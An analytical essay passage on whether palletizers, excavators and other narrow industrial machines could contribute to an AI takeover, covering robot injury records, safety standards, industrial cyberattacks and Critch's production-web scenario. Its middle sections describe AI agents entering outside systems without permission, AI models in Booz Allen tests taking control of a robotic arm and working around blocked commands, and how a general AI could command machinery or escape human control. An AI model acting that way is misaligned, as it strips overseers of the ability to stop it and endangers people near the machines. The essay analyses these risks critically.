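This is a good reason to expect that a stretch wrapper installed today will be doing much the same thing in 2040. It is a weaker reason for excavators, because a retrofit kit like the one EU-OSHA studied can give an existing machine a new controller within hours. In both cases, old wiring delays more capable controllers but does not rule them out.

The sceptics therefore call these machines harmless for a different reason than Carlsmith or Aguirre would. Bundy and Brooks think AI in general is too limited to threaten humanity, and a palletizer is a particularly limited example. Carlsmith and Aguirre look at the properties of each system, so they can call a palletizer harmless while worrying a great deal about other AI systems. If someone built a general AI, the sceptics' reason would fail, but the palletizer's controller would still have no strategic awareness and could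 still only stack boxes. The assumption that no general AI will command the machine would lose its support. In 2017 "there is no such thing, and there won't be for a long time" was a respectable defence of that assumption, but it is much weaker now.

### A death at a pepper-packing plant

The sceptics' claim about accidents does not depend on their forecasts, and a death in South Korea in November 2023 fits it closely. The machine involved was one of two pick-and-place robots at a plant in Goseong that packs bell peppers and other vegetables for export. It did the work of a palletizer, lifting boxes of peppers onto pallets.

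The man who died was in his 40s, worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensors before a test run. A sensor problem had delayed the test from 6 to 8 November, according to the BBC's *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea*, which relies on the Korean news agency Yonhap. A plant official said the testing followed a workflow change to make the robot more efficient, TechInformed's *man crushed by robot likely human error* reports. While the man was working, the arm gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. Police said the accident happened on the evening of Tuesday 7 November, though the BBC says he was working late on the Wednesday.

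The fullest account is an Associated Press report, published in The Star as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). A police official told the agency that security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands. The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, so the box had probably triggered the arm. The official rejected the BBC's report that the robot had confused the man with a box of vegetables, saying "this wasn't a very sophisticated machine". The head of investigations at the local police station likewise said that it was not an advanced, AI-powered robot, in remarks that also appear in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023).

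The official's objection is correct. A controller can mistake a man for a box only if it can represent men as well as boxes. According to the police, this one detected a box within reach and ran its usual cycle, as it presumably would have done if the box had been hanging from a string. A hostile machine would have needed to represent the man and to have some preference about what happened to him, and nothing in the police account suggests that the robot did either. More understanding would have made it safer, because a controller that could recognise a person could have stopped.

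These accounts date from the first days of the investigation. Police thought human error more likely than a fault in the machine, but they had not yet ruled out a defect or poor design.

Three much older American cases, all recorded by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), follow the same pattern. In 1987 a worker went into a palletizer that stacked bags of sugar, to clear a jam. According to OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, he moved a bag that had apparently been blocking a light-beam safety device, and the machine started up and crushed him. The case is classed as an injury, not a death. In 1990 a forklift operator reached into another palletizer to straighten an empty pallet and tripped the electric eye that tells the pallet elevator to rise. The elevator pinned him against the frame and killed him. In 1996 a man running a soft-drink palletizer went in to clear a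 photoelectric cell, and the lift came down on him when the computer tried to reset its cycle. In each case the controller received a signal that normally gave information about a load, and it responded as it would have to a load.

### What the injury records count

Individual cases may not be typical, but several studies cover many of them. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses the US census of fatal work injuries to identify deaths involving robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses Korean accident reports in a similar way. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) draws on OSHA's reports of severe injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, so it also includes minor injuries.

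| Study | Place and years | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured an operator | 369 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | Severe accidents | 77 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 |

Many of these accidents happened when someone was fixing, cleaning or adjusting the machine. Layne found that 24 of the 41 American deaths involved maintenance. The task was recorded for 17 of those, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. In Korea 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and another 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but often because the worker was doing something unusual, such as removing a stray object without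 first stopping the machine. A fenced robot is mostly dangerous to people who have a reason to go inside the fence, as the technician in Goseong did.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions, such as a malfunction or a breakdown. The most common unsafe behaviour, in 148 cases, was going into or reaching into a dangerous place. This doesn't necessarily put most of the blame on workers, because Lee and colleagues also point to underlying causes in heavy workloads, haste, tight deadlines and missing procedures. They also assign each accident only one direct cause, although a worker's haste and a gate that doesn't stop the machine can easily contribute to the same accident. The talk of "human error" in Goseong should be treated with the same caution.

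The studies differ widely in how far a robot caused the injuries. In 32 of the 41 deaths Layne studied, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. Of the Ohio claims, by contrast, 202 involved a robot that was not powered at the time, and 222 were classed as overexertion and similar strains, such as those from lifting parts. Most of the Ohio injuries were fairly minor. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work, and only one was for death benefits.

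The trends are encouraging, though none of the studies can fully explain them. American deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but the study has no data on how many robots were in use or how many hours people spent near them. It also has no comparison group to separate the effect of standards from that of better technology.

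Even the number of deaths depends on the definition of a robot. In 2017 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne later counted 20 fewer, over a period two years longer. He read each description and left out cases that mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's job, which may account for some of the difference. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" from January 2019 to February 2024. Nine are marked as fatal, including one death from natural causes and one in a robotic palletizer. A keyword list like this is useful for finding cases but not for estimating a rate.

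None of these counts has a separate category for driverless excavators and haul trucks. The closest evidence concerns mobile robots, such as driverless forklifts, which were involved in seven of the deaths Layne counted and 23 of the 77 severe accidents. The injuries they cause are different, with many broken legs and feet, because the machine comes to the person. These accidents may be a better guide to the risks on a building site than accidents inside a fenced cell, but these robots are much smaller than a 13-ton excavator.

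Bundy's description fits this evidence well. Machines with very little understanding hurt people one or a few at a time, and then someone switches them off. But a count of 41 deaths and no takeovers doesn't show that accidents are the larger risk. A permanent takeover could happen only once, so its absence so far is weak evidence about its probability. The injury records support the claim that these controllers understand almost nothing about the people around them, but they contain no evidence about what a more capable system could do with the same machines.

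### Fences, sensors and stops

The oldest safeguard is to keep people and robots apart. A fence surrounds the arm, and its gate has an interlock, a switch that cuts power to the motors when the gate opens. Where boxes have to pass through, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. It is a row of light beams across the opening, and the robot stops if anything other than an expected load breaks them. A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive floor mat can also stop the robot when someone comes near.

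A beam that stops a machine when a person crosses it has a different purpose from one that counts boxes, even if they look alike. The electric eye in the 1990 accident controlled the process, so blocking it made the machine move. The 1987 accident also shows that clearing a safety beam should not restart the machine. Someone outside the danger area should have to press a reset button. In 1996 the man went in through an opening that had no interlock, although the other gates had them.

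An emergency stop is a large button that halts the machine and keeps it halted until someone resets it. It helps only if somebody can reach it in time. In the first recorded American robot death, in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found him for 30 minutes, according to Layne. For maintenance, lockout is the stronger measure. The worker cuts the power at its source and puts a personal padlock on the switch, so nobody can turn the machine on while the worker is inside. Layne recommends guarding the cell, with full power shutdown and lockout for any non-routine work.

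An ordinary PLC can fail with an output stuck on, so the safety functions that act on signals from gates, beams and buttons usually run on a safety-rated controller. This typically reads each signal through two separate channels, compares them, and stops the machine if they differ. It responds to an open gate regardless of why someone opened it, and it can override the program that stacks the boxes. A properly separated safety circuit would therefore still stop the arm if an intruder had changed that program.

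In the accident reports, people usually defeated the safeguards, or nobody had installed them. The main causes of the 77 severe American accidents included guards and interlocks that were inadequate or easy to bypass, lockout failures, and collision sensors that could not detect a single limb, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026). How well a fence protects workers depends on their routine, because someone who has to clear ten jams a shift has a strong motive to prop the gate open.

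### Standards and machinery law

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers its use in a particular installation. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot", Hamrikova and colleagues explain. Only an application can be collaborative, and only after someone has checked that people can safely share the space with it. The standard describes three ways of arranging this:

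- Under hand guiding control, the operator leads the arm directly.
- Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops as the person approaches.
- Under power and force limiting, contact is possible, but the robot keeps its force low enough not to injure anyone.

The change of wording reflects a real problem, since the same robot arm can be safe in one installation and dangerous in another. Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments at the German Aerospace Center in which researchers drove a lightweight arm carrying sharp tools, such as a knife and a screwdriver, into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection the tools went in deep, but with force sensing the researchers saw no injuries. Yet a robot with force limiting broke a seven-year-old's finger at a chess tournament in Moscow. Whoever set it up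 had reportedly fitted a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect people, and had not properly assessed the risk of a child behaving unpredictably.

Excavators need different rules because they move around a site that nobody can fence off completely. ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earthmoving and mining machines and their supporting systems. Much of the protection still comes from keeping people at a distance. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) relays advice to stay out of the risk zone around a powered machine until it is in emergency stop or has no power, and to consider radio tags that warn when someone is too close. The trenching kit's pedestrian detector, which is part of its safety system, is itself a product of machine learning.

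European law is about to treat such components more strictly. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace an older directive, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify much ordinary machinery themselves, but an outside body must take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The same applies to safety systems of this kind built into a machine. The rule would cover a pedestrian detector that kept learning on site, but not an ordinary gate switch. It is less clear whether it covers a detector that learned from examples and stopped changing before delivery, because such a component may no longer count as "self-evolving".

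## The case that a general AI could command the machines

The purpose of an excavator's digging comes from its driver, who does not have to be human. If a general AI took the driver's place, the excavator controller's lack of strategic awareness would no longer matter, because the AI would do the planning and the controller would only have to dig.

This is the main argument against assuming that no general AI will command a single-purpose machine:

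1. A single-purpose machine carries out any valid order within its range, whatever the order is for.
2. A general AI could come to give such orders, either because people put it in charge or because it broke in.
3. Therefore the machine could help an AI system to take over, even though the machine itself has no aims.

The machine's narrowness strengthens the first premise. A human driver told to dig up a hospital's water main would probably ask why, and might refuse or call the police. A trenching controller compares the ground with the plan and checks for pedestrians, but it cannot represent a hospital. Anyone who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of a great many people, some of whom could refuse. A machine that cannot refuse removes that obstacle, at least for the work it can do.

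The argument is strongest for machines that can do many different tasks, such as excavators and robot arms. A general AI that controlled a stretch wrapper could use it only to wrap pallets.

### Could a general AI operate them?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that physical work poses no special barrier to AI, because a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He says remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He also points out that people have long done skilled work at a distance. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have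 been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but in his view they lacked the ability to see and think.

For machines that people already operate from a distance, Binder's claim is true almost by definition. Steering an excavator from an office is a remote job, so a system that could do every remote job could do that one. Binder thinks current AI systems are not close to this. The claim is less certain for physical work in general, because a machine in contact with the ground may need a correction within a fraction of a second, whereas an engineer can spend a minute thinking about a drawing.

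Experiments with human operators suggest that the reaction time required depends heavily on the task. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a system for operating humanoid robots remotely, which the researchers tested with added delay, running ten trials of each task. When the delay rose from 50 to 200 milliseconds, the share of ping-pong balls the robot returned fell from 80% to 20%, and the time it could balance a ball fell from 7.3 seconds to 1.5. Stacking cubes, which is much more like palletizing than ping-pong is, only became slower, taking 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6.

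An AI operator might react faster than a person, but that would remove only part of the delay. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) attributes some of the delay to limited bandwidth, distance and signal processing. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) adds the time it takes for the robot to move and the video to come back. When the video lags, operators overshoot, wait to see what happened and then correct in the other direction. The paper advises designers to work on filtering, movement and video before trying to speed up the computing, which suggests that a faster operator would help less than one might expect.

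Touch is harder to assess. An operator can see a bucket meet the soil, but may need to feel whether it has hit a pipe. In *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024), operators felt the force that a distant follower applied to a surface. With direct force feedback, the response oscillated more as the delay grew towards half a second. At longer delays, the operator moved slowly and carefully, but still pushed deeper and deeper into the surface before feeling anything. Delay had little effect when a computer model of the surface gave the operator immediate feedback and the follower's side controlled its own position and force. Participants in *Brain Functional Connectivity under Teleoperation Latency* (2023) also placed objects more accurately under delay when they received immediate touch cues.

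But force feedback doesn't always help. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), a paper on robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, cites earlier research that found no significant benefit from force feedback in simulated navigation. In one of the paper's own checks, all nine remote attempts reached their target over ordinary network connections. None of these experiments used an excavator, whose heavy hydraulics behave very differently from a humanoid's arm, so the exact delays don't apply to excavators.

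In all the experiments, an operator controls the movements directly. A machine with a good controller needs much less from its commander and is easier to command from far away, because it makes the fast corrections itself. The ETH Zurich excavator, for example, plans every pass of the bucket once someone has selected the shape of the hole, so a commander could take ten minutes to choose the shape without spoiling the work. A general AI would need quick reactions and a sense of touch mainly to make the excavator do something its controller was not built for.

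### How orders reach the machines

The simplest kind of order is a job file, which is data describing the work, such as a palletizer's stacking pattern or the shape of a trench. A person can enter it at a panel, or the plant's software can send it over the network. Whoever controls the job file can only choose among tasks the controller can already do, so a palletizer given a wrong job file would still stack boxes, but in the wrong place.

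Remote control gives a commander more freedom, because it allows any movement within the machine's physical and safety limits. Caterpillar advertises construction machines that can work independently or under remote control, and says that testing on large building sites is about to begin. Remote control has good uses, such as keeping people away from an unstable slope, but the machine responds to commands in the same way whether a person or an AI sent them.

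Unlike a job file, a software update can change what the controller is able to do. Updates usually come from the manufacturer or the firm that installed the machine. An update takes longer to prepare than a job file, but it can affect every machine of the same model, and it stays in place until someone replaces it.

Software that coordinates a fleet puts command of many machines in one place. Waldschmidt (2026), in *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*, reports that Caterpillar's VisionLink and MineStar software connects machines and coordinates their work across a site. According to the company's chief technology officer, operators and site managers at Luck Stone's quarry now manage fleets instead of driving machines. Firms may want to give this screen-based work to a general AI. A quarry that did so would hand over command in the ordinary course of business, with no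 hacking needed, and could take it back only as long as its staff kept the authority and skill to do so.

A stretch wrapper with no network connection is controlled by whoever is standing at its panel. A general AI could pay or trick that person into changing the settings, but the worst result would be badly wrapped pallets. To reach a thousand such wrappers, it would need people at a thousand panels, whereas one planning system may direct every excavator on a site.

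Most factory equipment falls between the two. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter essay by Hammer that draws on US government records, describes how utilities connected their controllers to outside networks so that staff could check a plant from home and suppliers could log in from another state. This saves travel and lets two people run a plant that once needed six. Firms can limit the exposure by dividing a network into zones and blocking any traffic between them that hasn't been explicitly allowed. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, a past president of the International Society of Automation says that plants following this standard should face little risk from the AI features now appearing in control software. That is reasonable, but the zones block only the traffic that the owner wants to block, so they don't protect against an AI system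 that the owner has put in charge.

### When outsiders have caused physical effects

Outsiders have already commanded industrial equipment against its owners' wishes, at least crudely. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. In December 2015, attackers linked to Russia cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored power within hours by operating the substations manually.

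Hammer's essay describes two smaller American cases. In November 2023 attackers put a message on the screen of a controller at a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. The wider campaign compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make, and US agencies attributed it to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

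The attacks reported in 2026 did more damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer, and that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The firm that handled the response blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front for the Iranian state. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* briefly mentions that hackers in France interfered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires.

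Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that within six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. It says they also put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* links suspected Iranian state-backed hackers to the incidents at American water systems. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

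Such attacks are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Waterfall sells protection against these attacks, so it has no obvious reason to undercount them, but victims may not disclose every attack.

Sending a command to an industrial controller is fairly easy, but knowing which command will do lasting harm takes engineering knowledge that most attackers never acquire, which helps explain why damaging attacks have been rare. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky called many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". One malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants contained a mistake that made it delete itself before it did anything. A general AI that had read the manuals might have both the knowledge and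 the patience, so the past rarity of such attacks is only weak evidence that they will stay rare.

All these intruders stopped, flooded or broke something. None got a plant to do useful work for them over months. That is much harder because it requires materials, maintenance and staff who don't notice or don't object. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can misuse industrial machines, but they provide very little evidence about whether an AI system could run them.

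### Have AI agents reached machinery?

AI models can now do much of the technical work in such an attack. The consultancy Booz Allen had several unnamed models attack a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant, and they achieved all eight objectives it set. One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the outer network to acting among the industrial controllers. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that human operators approved every action that could have a physical effect, that Booz Allen chose both the environment and the objectives, and that nobody has independently replicated the tests. Moving an arm is also much easier than getting it to do skilled work.

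A second test, by the security firm Frenos, examined planning alone. Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to construct attack plans. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the ten succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The other models did far worse, and the best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%. According to Yeni Şafak, some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker would not have had, and Frenos did not claim that the models could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

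Outside the laboratory, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026, using Claude and GPT models for much of the work. The attacker also used the models to look for a way into the control systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area, but WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attempt failed. The security firm Dragos, which investigated, found that the models had invented no new methods but had made known ones much quicker to use. A person gave the orders throughout, so this was misuse of AI rather than an AI system acting for itself.

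Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their AI agents also entered outside computer systems without permission in 2026. None of these cases is publicly known to have reached industrial machinery. The incidents described in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) involve hospital statistics, a cryptocurrency wallet and internal software. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September and was still reviewing what its agents had done, so a case involving machinery could yet come to light.

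The agents' behavior does at least show that the second premise can come true without anyone wanting it to. They were mostly trying to finish assigned tasks, and they exceeded their permission to do so. But breaking into a website to get data for a task does not mean that a system is trying to gain power over people, much less that it could run a quarry.

### Taking the machines back

The usual reply is that people on site can stop a machine no matter who is commanding it. Opening the gate around a palletizing arm still halts it if the safety circuit is properly separated from the program. A fixed arm cannot follow people out of the building, and they can cut its power from outside the cell. A tracked excavator can leave its site, but only at about walking pace, and it will eventually run out of fuel.

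Booz Allen's tests partly support this reply. On one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, and a controller initially rejected a command to stop. But the models often got round such obstacles by changing their approach, so software settings are a weaker safeguard than a physical switch. A stop button also doesn't help when an attacker wants the machine to stand idle, since it can protect the people around a pump but can't keep their water running.

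People on site can stop a machine and can often do its work themselves, as they did in Aliquippa and in Ukraine. This protection weakens as firms save on labour. A plant that two people run remotely has fewer people to handle an emergency than one with six on site, and drivers who have spent ten years managing a fleet from a screen may no longer dig well. Practice helps, and Hammer notes that US rules require gas-pipeline operators to rehearse going back to manual operation. A quarry with a driverless fleet could do the same.

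The most important part of the reply is that damaging a plant is different from holding power. The intruder at the Israeli food producer also locked the operators out of their own control system, and briefly had more command over it than they did. The engineers rebuilt it within a week. To hold on to power, the intruder would have had to indefinitely keep the engineers out or make them afraid to act, and nothing in a refrigeration system makes that possible.

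### Sabotage, coercion and lasting control

Sabotage can damage or stop something in seconds, but its effect fades as people repair the damage. Coercion makes people do something by threatening damage, so it works only while they believe the threat and cannot remove it. Only lasting control that people cannot reverse amounts to takeover.

The ratings below assume that a general AI has gained command of each machine through whatever connections the machine has. They are judgements of what one plant or site could contribute to a takeover.

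| Machine | Sabotage | Coercion | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch wrapper, unconnected | Negligible: someone at the panel would have to cause the damage | None: staff can wrap by hand | None |
| Palletizing arm on a plant network | Some: it could halt a line, damage goods or injure someone inside the fence | Weak: staff can cut its power and stack by hand | Slight: it could handle goods for a supply chain that the AI system already controlled |
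| Networked excavator fleet | Considerable: it could damage a site and whatever lies buried there | Limited: the threat lasts until people disable the machines | Slight alone, more as one part of an automated industry: it could dig and load without drivers |

An attacker could coerce a town more effectively through its water or electricity than through any of these machines, because a town cannot do without its pumps for long. But Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal groups mostly avoid physical harm because it is bad for business. According to the article, states probably hold back too, because the victim could respond in kind. An AI system seeking power might not care about money or retaliation against a country, but it would still have a strong reason to avoid early sabotage, which would alert people who could shut it down. If that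 reasoning is right, excavators attacking a city are unlikely to be the first sign of a takeover.

The machines' contribution to lasting control is less dramatic but probably more important. An AI system that had escaped human control would still depend on power stations, data centres and chip factories, which a very large number of people currently keep running. Those people could strike, sabotage the equipment or leave. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. Full automation would remove that need, because an automated economy could build weapons without workers. He is writing about states and rulers, but the same reasoning applies to an AI system that needed human cooperation to survive. A driverless excavator would help such a system mainly by doing its usual job, quarrying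 stone or digging foundations, after the people who used to do that job had stopped cooperating.

This gives a rough way to set out the risk that outside command adds:

added risk = P(a general AI seeks power) × P(it gains and keeps command of the machines, given that it seeks power) × P(the machines turn a failed takeover into a successful one, given that it keeps command)

The documented attacks are evidence only about the half of the middle term that concerns gaining command. They show that outsiders can get into industrial systems, sometimes with serious results, and that the owners have so far regained control. The last term is close to zero for a wrapper. It could be larger for excavators and robot arms, but only if an AI system were nearly able to take over, physical labour were the main thing it lacked, and it could find enough machines and keep them fuelled and repaired.

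## The case that many narrow systems could together displace human control

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. Firms and governments might automate one job after another, each for ordinary reasons, until nobody could direct or stop the result. Many narrow systems would then add up to a danger, even if every machine still did the job its owner bought it for.

### The production web

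In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how this could happen in business. His story of a "production web" runs as follows:

1. Software companies sell management assistants that analyse a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff by itself, and firms that do without it fall behind.
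2. The most automated firms close deals faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. They include firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually the group needs nothing from firms outside it.
3. One of the firms develops an engineering assistant, which also upgrades the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.
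4. The firms stop waiting for banks and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is very hard to prove in court that the firms do any harm.
5. People finally agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' sites are everywhere and well defended, so nobody can stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

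Loosely speaking, each firm tries to produce as much as possible in its own industry. But its real objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network of numbers that developers tuned in the software's early days to yield productive business practices.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs to keep up. Governments could then shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war. Every version ends the same way because competition drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Correcting or closing a single firm would likewise leave the others competing as before.

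The table separates work that single-purpose machines could do at each stage from work that needs broader AI. Critch does not divide the work this way, so the entries are judgements.

| Stage | Single-purpose machines | Broader AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated management | Nothing | Directing staff, settling disputes, choosing strategy |
| Trade among automated firms | Digging, hauling, stacking and wrapping what the firms sell | Finding partners and negotiating terms |
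| Replacement of workers | Repetitive physical jobs, with a different machine for each | Engineering, repairs and software development |
| Loss of oversight | Almost nothing | Making deals too fast and complex for auditors to follow |
| Failure to stop the firms | Producing the goods that people have come to depend on | Anticipating opposition and organising a defence |

Palletizers and excavators therefore do much of the physical work in this scenario but make none of the decisions that remove human control. If people still managed the firms, a board could order every palletizer to stop. Software managing firms that had no machines would still depend on human workers for physical work, and they could refuse to do it. The machines matter most in the third and fifth stages, where they help make the firms independent of workers.

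A firm might assemble the management software from separate tools for purchasing, scheduling and negotiation rather than use a single general AI, much as Carlsmith's coordinated specialists can act together as a fairly general agent. But a person or other software would have to coordinate the tools. In the production web story, narrow machines work under broad management, and the story gives little reason to think that they could displace people without that management.

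### Why would the owners stop benefiting?

In the discussion under the post, several critics accepted that competition would push firms to automate and invest heavily, but did not see why the owners would lose out. A firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and produce efficiently, but the proceeds would go to the shareholders, who need food, water and air like everyone else. An automated chief executive that served them would warn the board that the firm was heading for disaster. If it kept quiet, they argued, it was misaligned, meaning that it was not trying to do what its owners wanted. Fixing that fault would prevent the disaster, and competition would matter mainly because it tempted firms to use misaligned software.

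Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, and the directors correct its decisions. The meetings slow the firm down, so the directors increasingly tell it to act without them, even though it may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that they all slow down together, but they never agree to do so, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

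He also warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. One to the power of a million is still one, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If each decision has a 0.9999 chance of suiting the owners, a firm that makes a million independent decisions is practically certain to get some wrong. For these mistakes to displace human control, they would also have to point the same way and go uncorrected, and the arithmetic does not show either.

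The critics were not satisfied. To them, a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. One of them also tried to measure the competitive pressure. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. The critic estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is smaller:

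share after ÷ share before = 10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

On either figure, looking after people costs an owner some influence, but so slowly that it hardly explains a catastrophe.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was concerned about an earlier period, when a faction in one country might put speed ahead of human values and make the country productive enough to threaten its rivals, who would then copy it. Each step would be too small to prompt a treaty. The critic asked why the production-minded parts of rival countries would work together better than their governments did. American manufacturers that freely shared their methods with Chinese ones, for example, would lose out to manufacturers that charged for them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but gave no fuller example.

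Another critic doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its allies and China are few enough to negotiate and strong enough to control their own companies, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would hear about the danger in time. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that competing societies would loosen their control of technology until humanity died out this century, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates, not derived from data.

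The story also assumes that large firms quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. Brooks's observation that factories rarely upgrade suggests that they don't. Old equipment and reluctant customers would give people more time to notice what was happening, although people might not use that time.

The critics' argument about owners is stronger than Critch's. He describes a believable way for boards to give up their checks without being foolish and without any software disobeying. But he does not show how firms would then come to destroy their owners' air and water unless the software had also stopped serving the owners. His story explains why firms might deploy badly aligned AI managers more convincingly than it shows a separate danger that would remain if every manager were well aligned.

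### When institutions no longer need people

Even if the owners did well, most people might not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems need their work. If AI did the work instead, people would lose that influence, and their votes and purchases would count for less. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions and none sought power.

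The economic argument starts from wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output and that labour has received about 60% of that output for over a century. Most consumers have money because they can do useful work. If that stopped being true, firms would produce less for them and more for whoever, or whatever, had the money. The change could speed itself up. A quarry that expected to buy driverless excavators would have little reason to train new drivers, and the resulting shortage of drivers would be a further reason to buy the machines.

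Binder also points out that governments need citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials, police officers and soldiers can use their judgement or refuse an order, which limits what a government can do even without elections. They compare a heavily automated state with a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and respond less to everyone else. Culture could also come to depend less on people. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

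A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would cure poverty by making citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They call using one institution to make up for the failures of another in this way "shifting the burden". Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of their gains on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

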